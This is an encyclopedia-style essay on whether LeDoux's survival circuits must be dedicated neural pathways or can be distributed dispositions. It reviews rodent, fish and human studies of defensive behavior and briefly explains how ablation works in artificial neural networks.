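# Must a survival circuit be a localizable mechanism, or can it be a distributed disposition?

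## What a survival circuit is and what is in dispute

A survival circuit is a brain system that detects a particular kind of danger or opportunity, such as a predator or a source of food, and controls the responses to it. The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux proposed the term in *Rethinking the Emotional Brain* (2012) so that researchers could study the systems people share with other animals without first settling what those animals feel. Neuroscientists had usually named such systems after human emotions. For example, they called the cells that make a rat freeze at a warning tone its "fear circuit".

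The term "survival circuit" leaves open how the cells that produce defensive behavior must be organized. A brain may contain a distinct chain of cells that carries signals about a threat from the senses to the muscles and does little else. It may also produce equally reliable defensive behavior through the joint activity of many cells, most of which contribute to other behavior as well. Whether both arrangements count as survival circuits matters for animals whose nervous systems differ greatly from a mammal's. It matters even more for artificial neural networks, where a researcher may observe a behavior long before finding any part responsible for it.

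### The definition

In LeDoux's summary, survival circuits are "sensory-motor integrative devices that serve specific adaptive purposes". They take in information from the senses, combine it, and drive movements and bodily changes that help the animal stay alive or reproduce. He lists five functions as a minimum:

- defense against harm
- maintenance of energy and nutritional supplies
- fluid balance
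- thermoregulation, which keeps body temperature within a tolerable range
- reproduction

The list is organized by the problems an animal has to solve rather than by the familiar names of emotions. It has no circuit for anger or aggression, for example. An animal may attack to protect itself, to compete for a mate or to kill prey, and LeDoux assigns these attacks to defense, reproduction and feeding respectively. He likewise treats happiness as a single word for the effects of several circuits. He does not regard the five entries as final units either, since he thinks it unlikely that there is one unified circuit for defense, or one for reproduction.

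A survival circuit first detects a trigger. A defense circuit has to respond to predators and other sources of harm, but not to food or a potential mate. Some triggers are innate because genes form the relevant connections early in development. A rat, for example, responds to certain chemicals in the odor of a cat or fox without needing to recognize the whole animal. Other triggers are learned. In Pavlovian conditioning, for example, a rat that repeatedly hears a harmless tone while receiving an electric shock will later freeze at the tone alone.

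Detection then triggers responses. Defensive responses are often immediate and include freezing or fleeing, a change in heart rate, and the release of stress hormones. When the circuit serves feeding or mating and no food or mate is within reach, detection mainly causes the animal to search for one.

The circuit also changes what the rest of the brain and body does. Threat suppresses eating, drinking and sex, and a tone that a rat has learned to associate with shock will interrupt its feeding. A strong enough food cue can make a rat eat when it is already full. The active circuit also triggers the release of chemicals that change how readily neurons respond across wide areas of the brain, which sharpens attention to relevant stimuli and helps new memories form. LeDoux calls the resulting condition of the whole animal a "global organismic state". Part of it is specific to the circuit that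 started it, and part, such as general arousal, is common to many situations. He concedes that its exact nature is poorly understood because neuroscientists have lacked ways to record from the whole brain in enough detail.

This last stage makes the circuit's boundaries harder to locate, because the definition covers both the detection of a threat and the consequences of detecting it. Even if a small group of cells detects the threat, the consequences involve much of the brain.

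### Why the circuit is not the feeling

LeDoux introduced the new vocabulary mainly to separate these systems from conscious experience. His research had helped make the amygdala, a cluster of cell groups deep in the temporal lobe, famous as the brain's "fear center", a phrase he came to think misleading. He thinks that a snake causes both freezing and the feeling of fear, through different circuits, but that people conclude the feeling caused the freezing because the two happen at nearly the same moment. He would therefore keep "fear" for the experience and call the system behind the behavior a defensive survival circuit. He told John Horgan, in *Brain Explorer Rethinks Consciousness* (2026), that many colleagues' resistance to the term surprised him, because they already used "defense" and "fear" interchangeably. He said the term has since gained ground.

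In *A higher-order theory of emotional consciousness*, LeDoux and Brown (2017) propose that the feeling of fear is a state of cortical networks, to which the survival circuit contributes indirectly. They start from a family of theories on which a mental state becomes conscious only when the brain forms a further representation of it. In the case of the snake, the visual cortex and memory systems first supply a nonconscious representation of the animal and the harm it can do. When cortical networks represent this information again, the person becomes aware of a dangerous situation. To feel fear, the person must also represent the danger as a danger to themselves, which requires information about the self. Meanwhile, the survival circuit changes the body and arouses the brain, and both effects alter the information available to the cortical networks.

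They cite four lines of evidence:

- People's reports of fear correlate poorly with their behavior and bodily responses.
- Threatening pictures shown too briefly for people to notice still activate the amygdala and change the body, and the viewers report no fear.
- The same happens in people with blindsight, who have lost conscious vision in part of the visual field through damage to the visual cortex.
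- Damage to the amygdala disrupts bodily responses to threat and yet leaves people able to feel afraid.

The middle two findings depend on the assumption that people's reports capture everything they experience, which some philosophers, including Ned Block, deny. The evidence from amygdala damage avoids this problem because the patients do report fear, but it covers only one part of the brain. LeDoux and Brown also allow that fear may differ in quality or strength without the amygdala's contribution. Their theory predicts that damage to a survival circuit should weaken the feeling without abolishing it.

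The neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp held a contrary view of what these circuits do. He thought that circuits below the cortex generate basic feelings themselves, in people and other mammals. A commentary on *The Affective Core of the Self* takes his side and objects that LeDoux and Brown go too far in making emotion depend on an abstract representation of the self. The philosopher Andrea Scarantino also disagrees, in *Are LeDoux's survival circuits basic emotions under a different name?* (2018), but largely over words. He accepts that different circuits underlie defensive behavior and the feeling of fear, but he would use "basic fear" for the state that motivates the behavior, whether or not anyone feels it.

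On LeDoux and Brown's account, a survival circuit in an artificial network might be one of the inputs from which an emotion could arise. It would not show that the network feels anything, because the account also requires a system that represents those inputs again and includes the self in what it represents. It is also hard to infer feeling in a network from Panksepp's theory because, as LeDoux and Brown point out, his case for feelings in animals rests on the similarity between animal circuits and ours. The absence of a survival circuit would not rule out feeling either. In LeDoux's scheme, a person can fear freezing to death while the circuit for body temperature is active, or fear the result of an election with no survival circuit active.

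### Two answers

With feelings set aside, the remaining question is how a survival circuit must be organized. One answer is that a system has a survival circuit only if it contains an identifiable, dedicated pathway. "Identifiable" means that an investigator could pick out a limited set of parts that lead from the detection of the trigger to the response. "Dedicated" means that those parts serve only that function. A pathway could be identifiable without being dedicated if, for example, it carried signals for both feeding and defense.

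The other answer is that a reliable organization of triggers and responses is enough for a survival circuit, however widely the parts that produce it are spread. Philosophers call a standing tendency of this kind a disposition, such as the tendency of glass to break when struck. A single reflex, such as a blink at a puff of air, would still not qualify. The system has to respond to a range of threats but not to harmless things, and it has to coordinate its responses and suppress competing activities.

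Both answers agree that an animal has a survival circuit if a dedicated pathway produces the whole pattern. They disagree about a system that shows the whole pattern without such a pathway. The first answer implies that this system only behaves as if it had a survival circuit, while the second implies that it has one. Anatomy alone cannot settle the disagreement, because it is about what the concept requires. Tracing the pathway perfectly in rats would show how rats produce the pattern, but not whether other systems must produce it the same way.

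### LeDoux on both sides

LeDoux's own writings support both answers. In 2012 he described sensory systems that pass information about threats to "specialized defense circuits" whose core components are conserved across vertebrates. For the rat, he traced specific routes through the amygdala to the brainstem. He also defended this specificity against the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, who had pointed out that brain scans show similar areas active in different emotions. LeDoux replied that scans are too coarse to show whether the same cells are active. He noted that recordings from single neurons in monkeys had found separate populations in the amygdala for rewarding and unpleasant stimuli, and that finer imaging had found distinct cells for mating and for attack within one small region of the hypothalamus.

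That reply makes dedication depend on scale, because a region that serves several functions may contain cells that each serve only one. But LeDoux did not claim to have shown this in every case. He listed as an open question whether cells in the amygdala distinguish one survival function from another or simply register good and bad. If they only register good and bad, the same cells would take part in feeding, drinking and mating, and would be dedicated to none of them.

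LeDoux's way of classifying circuits supports the second answer. Most mammals flee on four legs, while people run on two, bats fly and whales swim. A definition based on any one of these movements would fail for the others, so LeDoux bases his criteria on the function that a circuit evolved to serve, and he argues that these criteria hold across species. They also let him include animals with no amygdala. He writes that insects and worms have their own survival circuits, and that whatever these share with mammalian circuits may be the principles by which small groups of neurons are organized rather than a common anatomical structure.

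Ten years later, LeDoux (2022) extended the argument to organisms without nervous systems. *As soon as there was life, there was danger* points out that single-celled organisms such as bacteria and protozoa approach useful substances and withdraw from harmful ones. Jellyfish and hydra, whose nerve cells form a diffuse net with little central organization, can learn in simple ways. Every organism must obtain energy, regulate its fluids, defend itself and reproduce, and how it does so depends on the body its species has.

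This is not a full endorsement of the second answer, because in the same paper LeDoux defines survival circuits as the *neural* means by which each animal species meets these universal requirements. A bacterium therefore has a survival function but no survival circuit in his sense. The single-celled cases are also weaker evidence for distributed organization than they first appear. A bacterium has no neurons, but it does have specialized parts. In well-studied species, biologists have traced movement toward food and away from harm to a small set of proteins that link receptors on the cell's surface to the motors that drive its swimming. Single-celled life shows that survival functions do not need nervous tissue, but it leaves open whether they need a dedicated mechanism. The jellyfish and the hydra are closer to the disputed case, because they have neurons that are not very centralized.

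LeDoux specifies what a survival circuit is for but says much less about how compact it must be. He was never looking for a center in the popular sense. He recalls that he set out to follow the flow of information from sense organs to muscles because earlier researchers had written as if functions were located in particular brain areas. Such a route may pass through many areas and still be identifiable.

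Scarantino's treatment of basic emotions suggests a middle position. He reads LeDoux's circuits as special-purpose mechanisms, much like the programs he posits behind basic emotions, but he denies that such kinds have an essence. He regards them as clusters of properties that tend to occur together because of underlying causes, with no single property that every member must have. If survival circuits are a kind of this sort, a dedicated pathway could be typical of them without being required. The position still requires an underlying cause for the clustering, so it only partly supports the view that the pattern of behavior is sufficient.

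### Units, weights, activations and ablation

An artificial neural network is a program that turns inputs, such as an image or a passage of text, into outputs through a very large number of simple calculations. Its basic element is the *unit*, which receives numbers from other units and passes on one number, its *activation*. Each connection between units has a *weight*, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next and whether it raises or lowers the next unit's activation.

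Suppose that a unit receives activations of 1 and 0.5 over connections with weights of 2 and −1. It multiplies each activation by its weight and adds the results: 2 × 1 − 1 × 0.5 = 1.5. Under one common rule, a unit passes on a positive total unchanged and replaces a negative total with zero, so its activation here is 1.5. If the second input rises to 3, the total falls to −1 and the unit passes on zero. (Most networks also add a constant to each total.)

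A training procedure sets the weights by adjusting them in small steps until the network does better at its task. In most systems the weights then stay fixed, while the activations change with every new input. The weights loosely resemble the strengths of the connections between neurons, and the activations resemble how vigorously the neurons fire. The network's standing tendencies therefore lie in its weights, and its activations are its state at a given moment.

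*Ablation* means removing or silencing a part to see what behavior is lost. In an animal, a researcher may destroy or temporarily inhibit a small region of the brain. In an artificial network, the researcher sets the activations of chosen units to zero, or to their average value, and runs the same inputs again. Suppose a network of 10,000 units steers a simulated animal that forages for food and flees from predators. If silencing twenty units abolishes the fleeing and leaves the foraging intact, those units look like part of a dedicated pathway. Alternatively, the animal might flee a little less reliably and forage less well with each hundred units silenced, with no small group making a special difference. In that case, the network could have a survival circuit if such a circuit can be a distributed disposition, but not if it must be a localizable mechanism, however well the animal escaped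 predators before the experiment.

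## The amygdala defense circuit as the case for a dedicated pathway

Rats and mice provide the best evidence that a survival circuit can be a dedicated pathway. Neuroscientists have traced threat signals from a rodent's ears and nose to the cells that make it freeze, and newer methods let them switch individual cell types along that route on or off.

### From a tone or an odor to freezing

One route, the tone pathway, makes a rat freeze at a sound that has previously come with a shock. LeDoux traces it through four stages:

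1. Signals about the tone reach the lateral amygdala, where signals about the shock also arrive. Training strengthens the connections that carry the tone, so that the tone alone can later activate the cells there.
2. The lateral amygdala sends signals to the central amygdala. Some connections are direct, and others pass through the basal and accessory basal nuclei (a nucleus is a cluster of nerve cells) or through small groups of intercalated cells.
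3. The medial part of the central amygdala sends signals to the ventrolateral periaqueductal gray. The periaqueductal gray is a column of cells around a fluid-filled channel in the midbrain, and "ventrolateral" refers to its lower side.
4. The periaqueductal gray acts on regions that control the muscles, and the rat freezes.

The odor pathway needs no training. A specialized smell organ in the nose detects chemicals from a predator and sends signals to the medial amygdala. The signals then pass through two parts of the hypothalamus, first the ventromedial hypothalamus and then the premammillary nucleus, before reaching the dorsal (upper) periaqueductal gray. Signals about innate threats that the rat sees or hears enter through the lateral amygdala instead and join the odor pathway at the ventromedial hypothalamus.

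A defender of the localized reading can build an argument on these pathways from three premises:

1. Damage to the pathway removes the defensive response and leaves other behavior intact.
2. Stimulating the pathway produces the response when no threat is present.
3. Other mammals have the same pathway, and it does the same work in them.

If the first premise is true, the response depends on these parts in particular. If the second is true, the parts do more than keep the animal healthy enough to respond. The third makes it unlikely that the arrangement is just a quirk of laboratory rats, and suggests that natural selection has preserved it for defense.

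### Switching one type of cell on and off

In *Ventromedial hypothalamic neurons control a defensive emotion state* (2015), Kunwar, Zelikowsky and colleagues tested the first two premises on the odor pathway in mice. They studied neurons that express the gene SF1. These neurons make up about 60 percent of the cells in the upper and central part of the ventromedial hypothalamus, and occur nowhere else in the hypothalamus or the amygdala. The researchers used a virus to make these neurons sensitive to blue light, which they delivered through an optical fiber.

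With no threat present, turning on the light for ten seconds made the mice freeze within about half a second. After about eight seconds of freezing, roughly half of the animals burst into undirected running and jumping. These bursts required light about five times as intense as freezing did. Much weaker light made the mice leave the side of a box where they received it, while moderate light interrupted feeding, mating and fighting. Stimulation also nearly doubled the level of a stress hormone in the blood, and some animals kept moving faster for 40 to 60 seconds after the light went off. Mice that had received strong stimulation in one chamber avoided it afterwards and still partly avoided it a day later.

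A single type of cell can therefore set off much of the pattern that defines a defense circuit, including the suppression of competing activities. But these cells may not organize the pattern themselves. SF1 neurons project to many other regions, and Kunwar and colleagues allow that one of those regions may produce the lasting state. They also cite another group's finding that stimulating the projections to the dorsal periaqueductal gray makes mice stop moving, while stimulating those to the anterior hypothalamus makes them flee. Individual SF1 neurons branch to both regions, so the same cell can belong to the routes for both stopping and fleeing.

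To test what happens without these neurons, the researchers used a second virus that killed more than 90 percent of them and left the neighboring cells they counted intact. They then compared these mice with controls, using between five and ten animals per group:

- When a live rat was behind a mesh, the mice spent more time close to it than controls did. Some climbed onto the mesh and pushed their noses through the holes.
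- When a tone preceded a shock, they were slower to start freezing at the tone but eventually froze as much as controls.
- In three standard tests of anxiety, which used exposed platforms, bright light and an unfamiliar object, they behaved less anxiously.
- When a dark disk expanded overhead, as if something were swooping down, they escaped and froze about as much as controls.

These results only partly support the first premise. The loss slowed learning about a tone, which damage to the odor pathway alone should not do, because LeDoux's tone pathway does not include the ventromedial hypothalamus. He had noted, though, that nobody had carefully explored whether the central amygdala also reaches the periaqueductal gray through the hypothalamus. The loss also did not affect every defensive response, since the response to the disk survived. Kunwar and colleagues suggest that this response may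 have redundant routes, that SF1 neurons may respond only to threats on the ground, or that vision may have a specialized pathway.

An earlier experiment had found a more selective effect. Silencing SF1 neurons with a drug weakened responses to a predator but not to an aggressive mouse or a shock. Kunwar and colleagues think that killing the cells removed more of their function than the drug did. If they are right, the earlier experiment made the cells look more specialized than they are, because the neurons that stayed active could still produce normal responses to some threats. Alternatively, the virus may have damaged neighboring cells of a type the team did not count, and the loss of SF1 neurons may not explain the broader effects.

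### Inputs and branches of the tone pathway

In *A brainstem-central amygdala circuit underlies defensive responses to learned threats* (2019), Gu, Piper and colleagues, including LeDoux, intervened at the central amygdala and studied its input from the locus coeruleus. This small group of brainstem cells supplies much of the brain with norepinephrine, a chemical that changes how readily other neurons respond.

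The researchers gave these cells an artificial receptor that responds to a particular drug. One version of the receptor quiets the cells and another excites them. Control rats received the same drug but had a fluorescent protein in place of the receptor. All of these rats heard three tones that each ended in a shock, and the next day the researchers measured how long they froze during five tones without shocks. In the experiments that excited the cells, the researchers used a weaker shock during training so that freezing had room to increase. The p-values below give the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the intervention had no effect.

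| Intervention | Rats with the receptor / controls | Freezing at the tone | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quieting the locus coeruleus | 9 / 7 | Lower | < 0.01 |
| Exciting the locus coeruleus | 9 / 7 | Higher | < 0.001 |
| Quieting its nerve endings in the central amygdala | 15 / 7 | Lower | 0.0015 |
| Exciting its nerve endings in the central amygdala | 10 / 8 | Higher | 0.0067 |

Putting the drug into the neighboring basolateral amygdala (the lateral and basal nuclei) had no effect, so the result depends on where the norepinephrine acts. Blocking norepinephrine receptors in the central amygdala also prevented the increase. A separate check confirmed that the drug excited the target cells but found only a statistically insignificant trend toward quieting them, so the evidence is better for excitation than for quieting. The researchers excluded 103 of their 382 rats because the virus or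 the drug had missed its target or because the animals froze as much before the tone as during it. The results therefore describe rats that had learned to fear the tone in particular.

This input affects the defensive response without being dedicated to it. Neurons in the locus coeruleus respond to all kinds of important or novel events, through any of the senses, and exciting them produced almost no freezing in seven rats that had heard the tones without shocks. A defender of the localized reading can reasonably say that the locus coeruleus adjusts the strength of a response that the tone pathway selects. But then the circuit does not include everything that determines how strongly the animal defends itself, and its boundary depends on a distinction between selecting a response and adjusting it.

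A study from September 2026 raises a different difficulty by adding a region that the standard map leaves out. Neurons in the amygdala often respond to a threatening tone for less than a second, although the animal may freeze for as long as the tone lasts. In *Amygdalostriatal transition zone neurons encode sustained cue responses to guide defensive behaviors*, Mills, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for longer-lasting activity in a strip of tissue beside the central amygdala. They trained mice with two 20-second tones, one predicting a shock and the other a reward. Many neurons in the strip stayed active throughout the shock tone, and they were more active in trials with more defensive behavior.

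Mills and colleagues then stimulated two types of neuron in the strip separately. Stimulating cells with the D2 dopamine receptor made mice freeze and avoid the place where it happened, while stimulating cells with the D1 receptor did neither. The mice could still balance on a rotating rod during stimulation, so the freezing was not simply a failure of movement. Inhibiting the D2 cells showed that mice need them for learned defensive responses to a tone.

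The strip receives signals from the lateral amygdala, but its main outputs go to the basal ganglia, a set of structures that help select actions, rather than along LeDoux's route to the periaqueductal gray. The tone pathway therefore appears to branch after the lateral amygdala, and normal freezing seems to need both branches. A defender of localization can accept a second branch because the D2 cells are an identifiable population. But the finding suggests that researchers had not traced the complete chain from tone to freezing.

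### How much other mammals share

LeDoux cites evidence that the amygdala nuclei involved in learned threats work similarly in rats, rabbits and monkeys, and that reptiles and birds have corresponding structures. Brain scans and the effects of brain damage suggest that human circuits are similar "at least to a first approximation", though he acknowledges that the human evidence is far less detailed.

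Montardy, Kwan and colleagues (2020), in *Mapping the neural circuitry of predator fear in the nonhuman primate*, looked for the odor pathway in marmosets, small monkeys that detect predators mainly by sight. When a screen rose suddenly to reveal a moving rubber snake, the marmosets fled, and the share of time they spent in an adjoining dark box rose from 4 to 93 percent. A protein that marks recently active neurons appeared in the upper part of the ventromedial hypothalamus and in the dorsal periaqueductal gray in two animals that saw the snake, but not in two control animals that saw a black cardboard box. Dyes that travel along nerve fibers showed dense connections from the medial amygdala to the ventromedial hypothalamus, and from there to the periaqueductal gray.

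The medial amygdala was a surprise because in rodents it receives signals from a smell system that has almost disappeared in primates. Montardy and colleagues suggest that it came to rely on other inputs as vision became more important. If so, the later stages of the pathway persisted through evolution while the way it detects predators changed. The evidence is thin. Only two marmosets saw the snake before the researchers examined their brains, the box did not move as the snake did, and poor staining prevented the researchers from measuring activity in the amygdala. Activity in a region also does not show that the region is necessary. Kunwar's mice responded to the expanding disk without their SF1 neurons, and a marmoset might likewise flee from a snake without this part of its hypothalamus.

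In *Human threat circuits*, Bertram, Hoffmann Ayala and colleagues (2023) compared human responses to three kinds of threat. Forty women learned that certain shapes on a screen predicted a painful shock, a video of a charging bear or a video of a man approaching with a knife. While the women looked at the shapes, brain scans showed that activity in the amygdala and hypothalamus differed with the threat they expected. For example, the right amygdala was more active when they expected the man than when they expected the bear or the shock. We would expect such differences if humans had separate circuits for pain, predators and members of their own species, as rodents appear to have. But LeDoux's objection to Barrett, that scans are too coarse to tell cells apart, applies here too. The same cells might respond more strongly to one threat than to another.

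The evidence therefore supports the third premise well as a claim about the general plan of the mammalian brain, but much less as a claim that the same cells have the same function in mice and people.

### Dedicated regions and dedicated cells

The amygdala is involved in feeding as well as defense. According to LeDoux, its lateral and basal nuclei also process sounds and sights that an animal has learned to associate with food, and they send signals to the lateral hypothalamus that promote eating. If "dedicated" applies to whole regions, the amygdala is not dedicated to defense.

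LeDoux holds that different cells in the amygdala handle food and threats. On this view, the defense circuit consists of particular populations of cells and the connections, or projections, between them. Destroying a region cannot test this claim, because the damage removes every population in it. Experimenters have to pick out the cells by the genes they express, where they send their projections, or what they respond to.

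These methods sometimes reveal finer specialization than LeDoux needed. *Food and water intake are regulated by distinct central amygdala circuits* (2025) describes separate circuits for eating and drinking in the central amygdala, a region that researchers had traditionally linked to defense. In the strip that Mills and colleagues studied, only 2.4 percent of the D2 cells changed their activity in the same direction for tones that predicted shock and reward. Another 38 percent responded to only one tone or responded to the two in opposite directions. The cells with opposite responses are hard to classify, because a neuron that becomes more active before a shock and less active before a reward distinguishes between them but may contribute to behavior in both cases.

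The methods also give conflicting results. *Population imaging of internal state circuits relevant to psychiatric disease*, a 2025 review, describes an older model in which one type of neuron in the central amygdala triggers defensive responses and another type, identified by a genetic marker, suppresses them. Recordings from single cells now suggest that neurons with that marker include both types, as do neurons with the other commonly used marker. Most cells in one of these groups distinguished pleasant from unpleasant events, but a minority did not. Neurons that share a marker may therefore not share a single function. The review also reports that the lateral amygdala's response to a shock depends on activity in the central amygdala, so signals do not flow only in the direction that the four-stage tone pathway suggests.

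Several recent studies have found cells that affect both defense and feeding. *Parabrachial Ntsr1 neurons modulate food intake and anxiety* (2026) describes brainstem cells that send signals to the ventromedial hypothalamus. When experimenters activated them, mice showed less interest in food in places that were unfamiliar or associated with shock. When not artificially activated, the cells became active as a mouse first approached the food, stopped responding to it after the first bout of eating, and were less active while the mouse ate. *Corticotropin-releasing factor neurons in the bed nucleus of the stria terminalis* (2026) links both avoidance and feeding to another group of cells, in a region closely connected to the amygdala.

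A cell that affects feeding may still be dedicated to defense, because defense circuits suppress feeding. The better test is whether the cell still influences feeding when there is no threat. The evidence on the brainstem cells is ambiguous. They may respond to unfamiliar food because it might be dangerous, which would make them part of defense, or they may help control eating more generally. The study proposes that they combine information about threats and appetite. On that reading, the cells weigh one need against another and are not dedicated to a single survival function.

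LeDoux's appeal to cells is reasonable, but it could become impossible to refute. Whenever a population turned out to serve two functions, a defender could suppose that it contained two smaller populations that each served one. To keep the claim testable, researchers have to name a population in advance and see what happens when they remove it. Kunwar and colleagues did this with SF1 neurons and found that these cells had a large role in defense but were not necessary for every defensive response. After removing the cells, they mostly tested responses to threats, so their results provide little evidence about whether the cells have other functions.

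### One defense circuit or several

The anatomy supports LeDoux's doubt that there is a single unified defense circuit. Signals about a conditioned tone and signals about a predator's odor pass through different parts of the amygdala and end in different parts of the periaqueductal gray. LeDoux notes that separate groups of cells within the odor pathway process signals about predators and about dangerous members of the animal's own species. The model that Bertram and colleagues take from rodent research has three circuits, one each for pain, predators and attacks by the animal's own species.

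The ends of these pathways also influence each other. LeDoux cites a 1998 experiment in which damage to the ventrolateral periaqueductal gray disrupted freezing, while damage to the dorsolateral part increased it. An experimenter who treated the periaqueductal gray as a single defense center might destroy both parts and learn very little. The result also complicates the first premise, since damage to a brain region that supports defense can strengthen a defensive response. One plausible explanation is that the dorsal part promotes active responses such as flight, which normally compete with freezing.

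Most of the evidence for the tone pathway concerns freezing, which rodents do mainly in confined spaces where they cannot escape. LeDoux wrote in 2012 that researchers had done little work on how the brain controls other responses to learned threats. Rats with a damaged central amygdala can also still learn to avoid a shock, so the pathway from the central amygdala to the ventrolateral periaqueductal gray may be a circuit for freezing rather than for defense as a whole.

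Some recent work has looked for what coordinates the different responses. In *Parabrachial CGRP neurons modulate active defensive behavior under a naturalistic threat*, Pyeon, Cho and colleagues (2025) used a predator-like robot to study brainstem cells that may act as a general alarm, affecting flight as well as freezing. In *A corticostriatal circuit mediates the switching of defensive responses*, Ge, Ren and colleagues (2026) conclude that connections between the cortex and the striatum, part of the basal ganglia, are responsible for the change from one defensive response to another as a learned threat comes closer. Kunwar and colleagues argue against models that give each response its own pathway, because the same SF1 neurons in their experiment produced avoidance, freezing or frantic running depending on how active they were.

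A defender of the localized reading can reply that there are several defense circuits, each dedicated to one kind of threat or response. This fits the anatomy better than a single chain does, but it makes each circuit narrower than the concept it is supposed to explain. The tone pathway does not detect predators by their odor, and SF1 neurons are not needed for fleeing from a shadow overhead. They are all defense circuits because their function is to protect the animal from harm, not because they share a pathway.

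## Defensive behavior without a single dedicated pathway

If a defense circuit is a dedicated pathway, destroying the pathway should abolish the defense. In several animals it does not, and in others so many neurons are active during the response that nobody knows which to destroy. These cases are not equally strong evidence against a localized circuit. Some rats still learn to fear a place after losing the use of part of the amygdala, and some fish still escape without their largest escape neurons. Both have a second route to similar behavior, and that route may itself be compact. People without an amygdala can still panic when they breathe carbon dioxide, but this shows only that a different threat can use a different route. The withdrawal reflexes of sea slugs and leeches come closer to distributed organization, because many neurons seem to contribute to a single response to a single stimulus.

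### A backup route for learned fear

Rats can learn to fear a place as well as a tone. In contextual fear conditioning, a rat receives shocks in a chamber without a warning sound. Researchers later return it to the chamber and measure how long it freezes. This learning normally depends on the basolateral amygdala, where the tone pathway also begins.

Ponnusamy, Poulos and Fanselow (2007), in *Amygdala-dependent and amygdala-independent pathways for contextual fear conditioning*, temporarily silenced the basolateral amygdala while rats were learning. The rats needed far more training than usual to form a lasting memory, but they eventually froze as much as rats with a working basolateral amygdala, and their fear was specific to the training chamber.

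When rats had received the extra training with a working basolateral amygdala, silencing it afterwards abolished their fear. When they had learned without it, silencing it again made no difference. An intact rat therefore seems to store only one copy of the memory. A second site could store it, but does so only if the basolateral amygdala is not working during training. An experimenter who silenced the basolateral amygdala only after training would conclude that fear of a place requires it, while one who silenced it throughout a long course of training would conclude that it does not.

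Fanselow's group later found a likely site for the backup in the bed nucleus of the stria terminalis, close to the amygdala. Rats with damage to both regions neither acquired nor expressed the fear, even with extensive training. The researchers also stopped neurons in the bed nucleus from making the new proteins a memory needs to last. This disrupted memories formed without the basolateral amygdala but not those formed with it. In Live Science's *Brain Has Backup Circuit for Fear*, Fanselow suggested that a working amygdala inhibits the other regions, which take over when it is inactive.

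This result helps a defender of localization, who can now point to two places instead of one. The two routes may not be fully separate. The bed nucleus has similar inputs and outputs to the central amygdala, so both routes may end in the same lower stages. Other experimenters have found that damage to the bed nucleus alone disrupts fear of a place but not fear of a tone. If so, the bed nucleus already helps produce fear of a place in normal rats, and after the loss of the basolateral amygdala it also stores the memory.

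The conference abstract *Positive experience shifts the fear circuit away from the basolateral amygdala* describes a shift in rats whose brains were intact when they learned, so it may be better evidence of how an intact brain works than a backup that appears only after damage. Rats with no previous experience of experiments needed the basolateral amygdala to form a fear memory, but not a group of inhibitory neurons in the lateral hypothalamus. Rats that had recently had a positive experience needed those neurons but not the basolateral amygdala. An abstract is weak support, but if the finding holds up, there may be no single set of cells that rats always need to learn a fear. A localist could still identify the cells in each case, but a full description of the circuit would also have to include whatever makes the brain use one set rather than the other.

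### Fish without Mauthner cells

Most bony fish have a pair of giant neurons in the hindbrain called Mauthner cells. A single impulse in one of these cells makes the fish bend into a C shape, away from a sudden sound or movement. *Concepts, goals and the control of survival-related behaviors* (Barrett and Finlay, 2018) reports that the bend can take less than 24 milliseconds in larval zebrafish. A clearer example of a dedicated pathway would be hard to find, but goldfish still made C-shaped startle responses after experimenters destroyed their Mauthner cells, though the responses began later.

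In *Survival and Axonal Outgrowth of the Mauthner Cell Following Spinal Cord Crush*, Zottoli, Faber and colleagues (2021) removed much more of the pathway by crushing the spinal cord of adult goldfish where it meets the brain. This injury eventually severs every nerve fiber descending from the brain. They tested the fish by abruptly lifting the tank. Ten days after the operation, the lift produced no movement of the trunk or tail. Startle responses began to return at about 70 days, but they were slower, weaker and less frequent than before the injury.

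Neurons other than the Mauthner cells must have produced the regained startle response. About a third of the Mauthner cells' damaged fibers did grow at least one sprout past the wound between 56 and 85 days after the injury. But when the researchers stimulated the fibers directly in fish that had regained the behavior, between 198 and 468 days after the injury, the trunk and tail muscles responded barely or not at all. In four other fish, the researchers had destroyed both Mauthner cells and crushed the spinal cord, and these fish startled again after 61 to 253 days. Zottoli and colleagues discuss candidates but do not know which neurons were responsible, so they avoid calling the behavior a "recovered" C-start.

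Studies of zebrafish have come closer to finding the alternatives. *High Behavioral Variability Mediated by Altered Neuronal Excitability in auts2 Mutant Zebrafish* describes larvae with a mutation that makes their Mauthner cells fire unreliably. The same fish would sometimes escape quickly, sometimes late and sometimes not at all. The proposed explanation is that the fish escapes quickly when its Mauthner cell fires, late when only the cell's homologs (a few similar neurons nearby in the hindbrain) fire, and not at all when neither does. If that is right, the only backup for this escape is a small group of neurons.

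Intact zebrafish have a second type of escape. It starts later, is less vigorous and more variable, and occurs mostly in response to weaker stimuli. *Prepontine non-giant neurons drive flexible escape behavior in zebrafish* traces it to a different group of neurons, farther forward in the brainstem. Some fish species have no Mauthner cells. *Development of the Acoustically Evoked Behavioral Response in Larval Plainfin Midshipman Fish* notes that these species startle too, but often much later and without the C-shaped bend.

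A localist can object that none of these is the same response. A delay of a few hundredths of a second may decide whether a fish survives an attack, so a slow escape does not replace a fast one. On this view, fish have a dedicated circuit for rapid escape and cannot escape rapidly without it.

The objection is sound for the rapid C-shaped bend, but less so for escape in general. Barrett and Finlay point out that predators learn to exploit predictable prey. The tentacled snake, for example, uses its body to startle a fish into turning toward its mouth. A slower escape in a less predictable direction may therefore be better when there is time. Barrett and Finlay describe a gradual change in larval zebrafish. With about 50 milliseconds more, the Mauthner cells are no longer involved in the computation, and the direction of escape becomes more random. At up to 200 milliseconds, the fish can take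 hiding places into account, and neurons throughout the brain contribute. The fastest response thus depends on an identifiable pair of cells, while slower ones appear to depend on progressively more of the brain.

### Panic without an amygdala

Damage to the amygdala on both sides of the brain is rare in people, and those who have it usually show little fear of external threats such as snakes. Researchers asked three such patients to take a breath of air containing 35 percent carbon dioxide, which causes a brief, strong feeling of suffocation. All three felt fear and had a panic attack. Only three of twelve people without brain damage panicked in the same test. Another patient with this kind of damage developed recurrent, spontaneous panic attacks.

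The amygdala is therefore not necessary for panic. But the experiment used a threat from inside the body, not one that people normally detect through the amygdala, and the patients' lack of fear of snakes suggests that no backup takes over for external threats. The case is thus weaker evidence for redundancy than the results in rats. Kunwar's mice similarly still responded to an expanding disk after losing cells that they needed to respond to other threats.

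Montardy and colleagues infer from the carbon dioxide result that circuits downstream of the amygdala are enough to produce fear. They note that electrical stimulation of the human ventromedial hypothalamus, a later stage of the odor pathway, can cause intense fear and panic. A signal that the body is short of air might enter the defense system there or in the brainstem, without passing through the amygdala. The amygdala would then be one of several inputs to a system with an identifiable core. But nobody has shown that the carbon dioxide signal reaches the ventromedial hypothalamus this way in these patients.

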